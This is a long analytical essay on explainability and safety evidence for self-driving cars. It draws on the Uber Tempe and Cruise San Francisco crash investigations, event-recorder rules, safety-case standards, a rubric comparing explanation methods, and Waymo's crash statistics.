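A survey put the problem to 296 people aged 18 to 73. Slides by Balcombe (2022), who chaired the ITU group, give the original percentages:

| What respondents expected of the software | Share |
|---|---|
| Be aware of the collision | 97% |
| Warn other road users of the hazard | 97% |
| Stop at the site | 94% |
| Alert the emergency services | 94% |
| Recall when it identified the risk of a collision | 93% |
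| Recall whether it detected Molly | 96% |
| Recall whether it detected her as a human | 91% |
| Recall what it did to avoid or soften the collision | 96% |
| Have similar recall for near misses | 88% |

Atakishiyev and colleagues give the figure for the hazard warning as 94 per cent in their text and 97 per cent in their table. The table is right. Seventy-three per cent of respondents expected a ban on driving software that cannot recall such things.

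The sample was probably not typical of the public, because ITU invited anyone to take the survey online and three quarters of respondents favoured travelling in autonomous vehicles. Atakishiyev and colleagues also conclude that most people hold the vehicle more responsible for such accidents, but these questions were about what the software should do and remember, not who was to blame.

The survey is good evidence that people want cars to keep records, but much weaker evidence that they want heat maps or generated text. Although Balcombe treats the answers about recall as a public demand for explainable AI, an ordinary log could hold every item on the list, such as a time, a speed or a label. None of the items concerns why a network failed to detect Molly.

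Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that investigators ask different questions about each phase of the crash:

- Before impact: did the car obey the traffic rules and detect the pedestrian, and did it brake, even if too late?
- At impact: did the car register that it had hit a person, and did it come to a full stop?
- After impact: did it report the accident to the authorities and the emergency services?

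They add that when a crash has no witnesses, it seems only an accurate log of actions paired with explanations could help establish the main cause. Two real investigations provide some evidence on whether this is true.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators data recorded by the driving system and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. They used these to reconstruct what the software had computed:

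| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's way |

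The changing labels mattered because of how the software predicted movement. Software needs at least two positions to estimate a speed:

speed = (new position − old position) / time between them

Whenever Uber's software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. This left it with one position and no speed, so it relied on the usual behaviour for the new label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

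When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, another written rule delayed braking by one second in case it was a false alarm. The delay may have mattered less than it seems, because Uber also limited how fast the braking force could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. Even if the car had started braking at once, it would have slowed only from 43 mph to about 35 mph before reaching her. It actually hit her at 39 mph. The chance to prevent the crash had mostly gone by the time the software recognised the emergency, although the radar had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

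Much of the cause lay outside the software, where no explanation of a neural network would have revealed it. A camera facing the operator showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the technical findings and mentions no XAI method. The investigators relied on the log and on a description of the rules that turned labels into predictions. Neither shows why the label kept changing. An explanation method might have helped find the reason, for instance by removing the bicycle from the laser data to see whether the label settled on "pedestrian". But Uber's engineers could repair the prediction without knowing why the label changed. They changed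 the software so that an object keeps its earlier positions even when its label changes.

Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. The company reported that this version would have correctly labelled Herzberg when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much the repaired prediction contributed.

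Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but the results suggest that an independent safeguard might have saved the pedestrian without anyone understanding Uber's classifier.

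### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their reports into one timeline.

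The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than 30 seconds. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. The robotaxi was travelling at 8.2 metres a second and could have stopped in a little over 4 metres with hard braking, so it needed to start braking within about 0.3 seconds to avoid hitting her. It issued the braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

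Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian. Koopman's timeline, which draws on the same analysis, shows that the robotaxi stopped doing so reliably about two seconds before the impact.

A second piece of software then had to work out what kind of collision had occurred, which determined what the car did next. It relied on the objects the car had been tracking just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the laser sensors, and the software wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car. Axios reports that this error led the robotaxi to pull over. The car had stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again.

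A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car made its final stop because one wheel was slipping against her body, and the software treated the slipping as a problem with the car's own motion. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

These details came from logged labels and tracks, the logged collision type, wheel and speed data, and camera footage. Remote staff also described what they had seen and heard when they connected. Nothing in Koopman's crash timeline comes from an XAI method. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the crash involved the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers.

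The case gives some support to a log that pairs actions with reasons. An entry such as "Side impact, pulling over" would have been wrong about what happened but would have accurately reported the software's reason for moving, much like the message about the 85 mph limit. An investigator who read it would know at once why the car had moved off and could focus on the error in collision type. But the entry would only put into words a value that the system had already logged.

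The records also contain answers to most of the questions that Atakishiyev and colleagues propose. Before impact, the car detected the pedestrian but sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, which Koopman thinks may have broken a California traffic rule. At impact, it misclassified the collision and stopped only for an instant. Within seconds, it sent its remote centre a three-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging.

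Even when crash records are good, the authorities may not see them. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### The same crashes with an end-to-end system

In both investigations, the revealing entries were intermediate results, such as the label "other", a predicted path that stayed still, or the collision type "side impact". A single trained network does not have to produce any of these. If the Tempe car had used such a network, investigators would have had the sensor data and a series of planned paths that continued up the road. They could have seen that the car did not respond to a person who was present in the data, but not whether the network had missed her, treated her as a stationary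 object, or expected her to stop.

They would still have had the network itself and could have experimented on it. They could have erased the bicycle, moved the pedestrian to a painted crosswalk, or brightened the scene to see which change made the car brake. For the Cruise crash, they could have blanked out the pedestrian's legs in the side camera's image. If the planned path had stayed the same, the network was probably not using them.

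For such a replay, engineers have to save the exact version of the network, all its sensor inputs (not only the video) and anything it carried over from earlier moments. Some models also use random numbers. Alpamayo-R1 starts each path from random values, so engineers would have to store those values or run the replay many times. Before changing anything, they should check that the unaltered replay reproduces what the car did on the road.

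Recorded data also stop being valid once the car behaves differently. If the car brakes four seconds early in the altered replay, the rest of the recording still shows the view from a car that did not brake. The replay can establish that the car would have started to brake, but a simulator is needed to estimate whether it would have missed the pedestrian, and the simulator may add errors of its own.

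Examining the network's internals is a less certain way to explain a crash, because Gagvani and colleagues found that a feature's response to a hazard was a poor predictor of its effect on braking. The object list of a modular end-to-end system would be uncertain evidence for the same reason.

All this makes an end-to-end system harder to investigate, but such a system would not necessarily have been more likely to crash. It would not have contained Uber's rule about discarding earlier positions, although training could have produced a similar weakness that nobody had written down.

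### Logs, replays and sentences

Replaying a crash with an altered input provides the best evidence of cause, because it tests whether the outcome depended on the suspected factor. The outcome can depend on several factors, so investigators need a further criterion to separate root causes from symptoms.

A log of what the system computed, recorded at the time, can be nearly as good as a replay when engineers know how the next stage used each value. Uber's planner took its predicted paths from the prediction software, so an entry reading "stays still" explains why the car did not slow down. In an end-to-end network, a logged number explains very little if engineers don't know its role.

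The text that a driving vision-language-action model writes should rank lower as evidence, because Manalu and colleagues found that the vehicle's path may barely depend on it. Investigators can still use it to choose which replays to run.

An explanation generated from video after a crash is the weakest kind of evidence. In Tempe, Herzberg became visible in the forward video only about two seconds before the impact. Given that video, a model like Video-LLaVA could easily have generated the explanation that a pedestrian appeared suddenly out of the dark. The radar had detected her more than three seconds before she appeared in the video. NTSB investigators also visited the road at the same time of night and found that visibility to the human eye was considerably better than the video suggested.

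Investigators used ordinary logs, sensor data and knowledge of the design to establish what the software had done in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes. Neither investigation supports the claim that only a log of actions and explanations would help. But both cars had modular software, and both companies had kept far more data than an ordinary car records.

### What the law requires a car to record

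US federal rules do not oblige a car to have an event data recorder. They specify what a recorder must store if the car has one, including speed, braking and seat-belt use. The trigger is an airbag going off or a change in speed of about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. That suits crashes that injure the people inside. Suppose a car weighing 2,200 kilograms hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 39 mph and carries them along. It slows by only about

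39 × 80 / (2,200 + 80) ≈ 1.4 mph

so the impact alone would not trigger the recorder. In Tempe the airbags did not go off. The Volvo's standard safety system did react 1.7 seconds after the impact, when it tightened the operator's seat belt because it had detected a possible departure from the road.

United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems, adopted in 2020, require a different log that records when the system was switched on or off, requested a takeover or began an emergency manoeuvre. This helps establish whether a person or the software was driving, which is not in doubt when the car is empty.

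At the time of the Cruise crash, California's vehicle code went further, requiring driverless cars in public service to store their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and companies to keep the data for three years. Engineers can learn a great deal by rerunning the software on this data. However, the required period ended at the impact, so it did not cover the time between about 2 and 9 seconds later, when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian.

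The following table compares these minimum records with the kind of full log that Uber and Cruise kept.

| Question about Molly | Event data recorder | 30 seconds of sensor data | Full log of a modular system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going, and did it brake? | Yes, if triggered | Probably | Yes |
| Did it detect her as a person, and when? | No | Only by rerunning the software | Yes |
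| Did it register hitting a person? | No | No | Yes |
| Why did it fail to detect her? | No | Perhaps, through altered replays | Not from the log alone |

If the car does not detect a collision, the system may overwrite even the better records. In 2021 Balcombe said that no standards existed for detecting collisions with pedestrians and no specific regulation covered the recording of near misses, according to Swissinfo's *On the road to regulating self-driving cars*. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) adds that if the Tempe collision had been less severe, the operator might not have noticed it, and the crash would have resembled Molly's.

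The same document describes another survey, in which most people believed that automated vehicles would stop, record the accident and call the police. They seemed unaware that the vehicles might be unable to do this and that the law might not require it. They also said they preferred cars with the technology, but were less willing to pay for it. ITU takes this gap as a sign that the market alone may not provide such records and that regulation may be necessary.

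## What a safety argument needs from an explanation

Unlike a crash investigation, a safety case has to persuade people before the car carries anyone. An explanation helps only if it makes one of the claims in the case easier to believe. For the pedestrian at dusk, the claim is that the car stops in time, which test results can support directly. An explanation might support a further claim about why the car stops. It might also lead engineers to a fault, but then the safety case would use the test results for the repaired network rather than the explanation.

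### Explanations in the York guidance and the ISO documents

The most detailed public method for arguing that a learned component is safe comes from the University of York. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers fill in a template argument with their own results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this process to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that it produces 34 pieces of evidence.

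Under AMLAS, the safety requirements must cover performance and robustness. For example, a detector might have to identify people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 in all the lighting conditions the car will meet. Interpretability is optional, and engineers may make it a safety requirement only if they can clearly link it to a safety outcome. A display that helps a remote operator avoid approving a dangerous manoeuvre could qualify, but one that only reassures passengers could not.

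Each requirement then needs at least one verification activity. Hawkins and colleagues describe two: testing on data that the developers have not seen, and mathematical proof. They allow others if engineers can justify them. Evidence about why a network brakes could supplement these activities. If interpretability is itself a requirement, Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking experts to evaluate the explanations. For the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give, this would measure plausibility, so faithfulness would need a separate test.

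Explanations fit more easily into the training stage. Hawkins and colleagues point out that when a learned model fails a test, it is hard to know what to change. In one of their examples, developers notice that many of the misclassified images show bright sunlight, and they collect more such images. An explanation method could help developers find the common factor when it is harder to see.

The York method has limits for newer cars that use language models. Its journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), mainly covers traditional networks such as image classifiers, not large language models. A carmaker that builds on a language model also depends on the model's provider for part of the assurance, as *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* notes. If the provider does not let the carmaker rerun the model on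 altered inputs or inspect its internal numbers, the carmaker can't check whether an explanation is faithful.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with causes more directly, in a section on the "cause-and-effect chain". In the central passage, quoted by Priyadershi and colleagues, a triggering condition activates a fault or a weakness in the AI, which produces an error that can spread through the system. In the dusk scene, poor light (the trigger) might expose the network's difficulty with dark clothing (the weakness). The network then misses the pedestrian (the error), and the planner brakes late. The document lists causal networks and counterfactual analysis among the techniques engineers can use, but does not detail specific AI methods.

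ISO 21448 provides a clearer basis for using XAI. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. Engineers can turn this analysis into a pass-or-fail test. A network that brakes for parked vans should fail, provided the analysis can detect the fault.

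### Right method, right context, right format

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument for the claim that a model is interpretable enough for its intended use. Engineers must show that they chose the right method, that the explanation reaches people in the right context (time, setting and audience), and that it has the right format. The method must provide the type of explanation the claim requires and be faithful enough to the model.

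For the dusk scene, the pattern leads to quite different explanations for different people:

| | Engineer | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Rerunning the network on altered images | Showing the object list that the planner used |
| Time | Before each software release | While the car is stopped |
| Setting | A laboratory with full access to the network | A control room |
| Format | Counts of changed decisions, with the failed scenes attached | Camera images, then the car's label and its confidence |

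Ward and Habli warn that after-the-fact methods can mislead even when engineers have tuned them for faithfulness. These methods may not capture causes, and they provide no way to choose between different explanations that fit the model equally well. A small change in the input may also produce a very different explanation.

Their own example, a medical system from DeepMind, avoids these problems by design. One network turns an eye scan into a map of tissues, and another makes a diagnosis from the map. Eye doctors work in the same order, so they can check the map. Ward and Habli regard this as faithful by definition, although nobody has explained either network. That is fair for the link between the networks, because the diagnosis depends on the scan only through the map. A modular car has the same advantage if its planner receives only the object list, but a driving vision-language-action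 model does not, because its planner receives the images as well as the text.

Ward and Habli suggest that a self-driving car may need to provide explanations only after an incident. This seems too narrow, since they also want explanations to help people predict and prevent harm. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward distinguishes projects that have to explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, from projects where an accident is unacceptable and people need to predict what the model will do. A self-driving car on a public street is at least partly the second kind of project.

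The pattern also has a gap in its main claim, that the model is interpretable, because this could be true of the model in a dangerous car. Ward and Habli leave a firmer link between interpretability and particular safety properties to future work. AMLAS partly fills the gap by requiring a link between every interpretability requirement and a safety outcome, but engineers still have to work out that link for each hazard.

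### What certification experts expect

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI certification and XAI between January and March 2024. They concluded that explanation methods can help developers find biases and failures but will probably have a limited effect on certification. A certifier needs complete and correct information about a system, and most explanations are partial or approximate. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that XAI methods are a valuable part of the safety argument for medical systems but are not sufficient to assure safety.

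The interviewed experts commonly used SHAP because it is open-source and easy to use, although they knew about the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability. In most cases developers had not made explanation methods part of their standard process, partly because the benefit seemed too small to justify the cost, especially on projects for outside clients.

The interviewees were a small group drawn from the researchers' own contacts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They already worked on these subjects, so it is unsurprising that they all thought explainability important. Their doubts about certification carry more weight, because such a group would be more likely to overrate XAI than to dismiss it. However, the interviews were not specifically about cars and took place before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800.

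### A safety case for a car that talks

If explanations were already used as safety evidence, they would likely appear in the safety case of a car that comments on its own driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents such a case for SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. SimLingo can describe the scene and take instructions in ordinary language.

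In this safety case, language is mainly a source of danger. A passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues listed nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. They then added "safe events", in which the car should obey. From these they built two reusable arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts adequate ones.

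The hazard analysis lists commentary as one of SimLingo's five functions, but Yu and colleagues do not use the commentary as evidence that the car drives safely, and they leave explainability to future work. This seems wise. Suppose SimLingo refused an instruction to reverse and wrote that a person was behind the car. The refusal would be good behaviour, but the sentence would not prove that the person caused it. Tests of other driving models have found that the path may hardly depend on the stated reason. An engineer could get better evidence by removing the person from the simulation and repeating the instruction.

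That test could also count against the car. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from a project of the University of Warwick and the driving company Wayve, uses a type of safety case that includes "defeaters", which are counterarguments that engineers must either answer or openly accept as remaining risk. Explanations may be more useful as defeaters than as support, because erasing the pedestrian from one scene can cast doubt on the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians, while supporting that claim takes many scenes.

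Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, allow explanations to support a safety case. Their classification includes causal or explanatory arguments and "mechanistic" evidence. But they write that people cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms, so arguments that depend on understanding the components don't fully apply.

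### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues tried to work out which explanation method an engineer should use for which claim in a safety argument. They turned passages from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 into 19 criteria, spread over seven stages of a vehicle's life, and judged six methods against each criterion.

One of the six, the structural causal model, is a graph of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. Engineers can use it to compute what would happen if they changed a variable. Causal tracing, a related method that Priyadershi and colleagues also class as causal, follows effects back to their causes. The other four are SHAP, Grad-CAM heat maps, counterfactual explanations and the text that a driving model writes about its decisions.

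A method scores 2 on a criterion if its type of output contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if it can't. The output's accuracy doesn't affect the score.

| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Driving model's text | 3 | 9 | 7 |
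| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Hazard identification has four criteria. The output should contain a directed chain from a condition in the input to the dangerous behaviour, give the size of the effect, list the triggering conditions, and control for confounding. Confounding occurs when a third factor creates a misleading link, as when rain makes a street both darker and more slippery. The structural causal model gets the full 8 points. The best of the four methods that are not classed as causal, the counterfactual explanation, gets 3. The lead of the causal methods is therefore

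(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a stage needs a causal method when this lead is at least 30 per cent.

| Stage | Number of criteria | Lead of the causal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | None (tie) |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | None (the model's text scores higher) |
| Verification | 2 | None (tie) |
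| Monitoring on the road | 3 | None (tie) |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

At the data stage, the criteria concern gaps in the training data and the conditions those gaps leave uncovered. For incidents, they include locating the fault and telling a root cause from a symptom. Monitoring needs a fast signal that something is wrong, and the driving model's text and the causal model each score 4 out of 6 there.

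### Why a ranked list is not a chain

SHAP does badly on hazard identification because it returns a list of inputs ranked by influence, which can't show how one factor causes another. For example, it can't represent darkness causing blur and the blur causing a missed pedestrian. More data or a better estimate of each value would improve the ranking but wouldn't add these causal links.

The missing arrows matter when engineers have to choose a remedy. Suppose a network's delay in braking, in seconds, is

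delay = 0.3 × darkness + 0.6 × blur

where darkness and blur are each either 0 or 1, and each is present in half of the recordings. On one test route, the blur comes from the darkness, because the camera keeps its shutter open longer at night. On another, it comes from a dirty lens. SHAP, filling in missing inputs independently, gives the same values for a dark, blurred scene on either route, but lighting the street has very different effects:

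| | Darkness causes the blur | A dirty lens causes the blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of darkness | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Shapley value of blur | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| Delay removed by lighting the street | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |

At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels almost 7 metres in the 0.6 seconds that separate the two. An engineer with only the Shapley values could not tell which route would benefit more from street lights.

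Priyadershi and colleagues base their scoring on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactual questions. An example of an association question is how late the car brakes, on average, when it is dark, written E[delay | dark]. The corresponding intervention question is how late it would brake, on average, if someone made the street dark and changed nothing else, written E[delay | do(dark)]. The two answers differ if dark streets also tend to be wet. A counterfactual question concerns one past event, such as whether the car would have stopped last night if the lamps had been on. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, Grad-CAM and the driving model's text at the level of association.

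For SHAP, this depends partly on how engineers run it. In the version used above, the software changes the network's inputs and records its outputs. This is a kind of intervention on the network, but it does not show how darkness and blur are related on the street.

### The pilot on 1,996 clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the methods on one driving vision-language-action model, using 1,996 recorded clips. They disturbed the images in seven ways, at several levels of severity, which gave them 79,840 clean and disturbed cases. They then fitted a structural causal model, using software that infers which variables affect which others from statistical patterns in the data, and repeated the analysis on ten random splits of the clips.

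At the strict significance threshold of 0.01, the causal model linked only brightness, darkness and random noise to changes in the planned path. At the more usual threshold of 0.05 it also found an effect for fog, but it missed motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor even at 0.10. A plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips found an effect for all seven disturbances.

This comparison is stronger evidence than Priyadershi and colleagues suggest when they call it correlational and recommend it for screening. They added the fog to the clips and left the rest of each scene unchanged, so the change in the path is the effect of an intervention in Pearl's sense. This controlled experiment on the network found more causes than a causal graph inferred from the resulting data.

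The pilot's results were even worse for diagnosis. When software had to identify the root cause from signals later in the chain, it was right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it had always named the most common cause (30.8 per cent).

In one case examined by Priyadershi and colleagues, altered brightness greatly shifted a car's planned path as it approached a stop signal at low speed. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, and the causal model's analysis identified a symptom further along the causal chain. The driving model's text did not change, but unchanged text was one of the criteria for the group from which the case was picked. Across that group, SHAP ranked the true disturbance among its top five inputs 52.9 per cent of the time. Its rankings had a weak basis because the model it was explaining accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation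 in path changes.

All three methods produced the type of output that the rubric predicted. This was almost certain to happen, because SHAP software, for example, returns a list whatever the data contain. Priyadershi and colleagues rightly call the result a sanity check.

### How far to trust the rubric

Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are the judgements of the people who wrote the criteria. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest. They also checked that lowering any single score by one step would leave all three leads above 30 per cent.

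Larger disagreements could change the result. Two of the four criteria for hazard identification, effect size and confounding, are their own interpretation of what the documents imply. Without those two, the structural causal model would score 4 out of 4. Based on the scores they report, the best other method would score between 1 and 3, so the lead would be between 25 and 75 per cent.

Priyadershi and colleagues also interpret "cause-and-effect chain" to mean a causal chain that meets Pearl's definitions, and they note that a looser reading would favour causal methods less. An engineer could read the passage as asking for a sound, well-supported account of how a hazard arises. People can draw that chain themselves, as they do in a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into an accident. Wagner and Carlan include one in which triggering conditions lead to a collision with a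 pedestrian. Each link can then have its own evidence, such as altered images for one and a braking test for another. The passages that Priyadershi and colleagues quote don't require a single XAI method to produce the whole chain.

Because the rubric scores only the type of output, a graph can also earn top marks easily. A structural causal model with every arrow pointing the wrong way would still satisfy the criterion for a directed chain. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the right type of output as necessary but not sufficient. The rubric is therefore most useful for ruling methods out. It justifies rejecting a SHAP ranking offered as a causal chain, though it gives little reason to trust a causal graph.

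The rubric also doesn't separate what in the input caused the network's output from what in the world caused the hazard. Counterfactual tests are well suited to finding the cause of the output, because engineers can run the network themselves, changing one part of an image and holding everything else fixed. They don't need to infer a causal graph from past data. Repeating the test on 500 scenes also measures the size of the effect. If Priyadershi and colleagues had scored a large set of such tests instead of a single counterfactual explanation, the score for hazard identification might well have been higher than 3. A score of 6 would reduce the causal methods' lead to 25 per cent, below the paper's threshold.

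These tests can mislead even when the editing is flawless. If a pedestrian and a painted stop line are each enough to make the car brake, erasing only one changes nothing, and an engineer might conclude that neither matters. Engineers therefore have to erase objects together as well as one at a time.

Claims about causes in the physical world need other evidence. Darkening an image on a computer doesn't make a camera hold its shutter open longer, so it can't show that real darkness causes blur. It also can't show how often people in dark coats cross unlit streets, or whether half a second's delay leads to a collision. Engineers need track tests, road data and the physics of braking to answer those questions, and a structural causal model may help combine the results.

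### One claim about late braking in the dark

Suppose engineers want to claim that a car travelling at 40 km/h in the dark starts braking within one second after a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. If it braked hard on a dry road, it would stop about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. The test results that follow are invented.

The car brakes late in 40 of 1,000 recorded night scenes. The engineers conclude that the cause is low contrast between dark clothing and a dark background, and they retrain the network with more such scenes. The car then never brakes late in 1,000 new scenes. The calculation used for rare fatal errors gives 95 per cent confidence that the car brakes late in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 scenes like these.

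Engineers could use the explanation to extend that result to streets outside the test. If low contrast was the cause, they can measure the contrast on a new street and check whether the test scenes covered it. If the cause was instead the flicker of one city's street lamps, the result may not apply elsewhere.

To rely on the explanation in this way, the engineers need to show that it is faithful. They can rerun the old network on the 40 late scenes with only the pedestrian's coat lightened and see whether braking starts on time. Suppose it does in 34 scenes, and an equally large change to the parked vans has the same effect in only 3. Contrast then accounts for most of the late braking, and 6 scenes still need another explanation. A heat map centred on the coat, or a sentence about poor visibility, would not be enough to show that the explanation is faithful.

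Editing the images establishes a cause inside the network, but the claim is about how the car behaves on a street at night. The engineers also have to put a dummy on a test track, dress it in coats of different shades, dim the lamps and measure when the real car brakes. This test would reveal any effect of blur or sensor noise that the edited images left out.

The evidence also has to cover the conditions in the claim. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 types of road sign, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations, and they ask engineers to look for combinations with no data. For pedestrians, four levels of light, three shades of clothing, three kinds of weather and four walking directions would make 144 combinations. A thousand scenes would average about seven per combination, and rare combinations might have none. If there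 were no scenes with heavy rain at night, the engineers could collect some, justify the gap, or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a car approved only for daylight that monitors the light and hands control to a human when it gets too dark. A Level 4 car would have to stop safely by itself.

Timing is easier for an assessor than for a passenger, because the explanation only has to arrive before release. But retraining changes the network's parameters, so the engineers have to repeat the coat test on every new version, including the one they have just repaired. They could also run it each month on new recordings from the fleet, as one of the indicators that Wagner and Carlan attach to claims. If lightening the coat again made the car brake earlier, low contrast would again be delaying its braking, and the company would have reason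 to doubt the claim.

Finally, someone other than the developers has to check the explanation. Hawkins and colleagues keep verification data away from developers, who might otherwise fix the particular scenes in the test without fixing the general weakness. For the same reason, a separate team should choose the scenes used to check the explanation and write down its predictions before running the edits. It might predict, for example, that lightening the coat will make the old network brake earlier and that repainting the vans will not. If the predictions fail, the engineers have to take the explanation out of the safety case. The 1,000 test scenes still count as evidence, but only for streets like the ones in the recordings.

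## Whether vehicles can be shown safe without explanations

If a company could show that its cars were safe using crash records, tests and backup systems, its safety case would not need explanations, even if its engineers found them useful. The strongest evidence of this kind is a long record of how cars performed with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo publishes one.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts crashes involving its cars regardless of who was at fault, and compares them with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

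| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The size of the reduction varies a lot with the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
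| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense city districts have more crashes per mile than suburbs. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human-driven cars collide after 100 miles each, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, and the per-vehicle rate is the fair comparison for a Waymo car.

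Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent.

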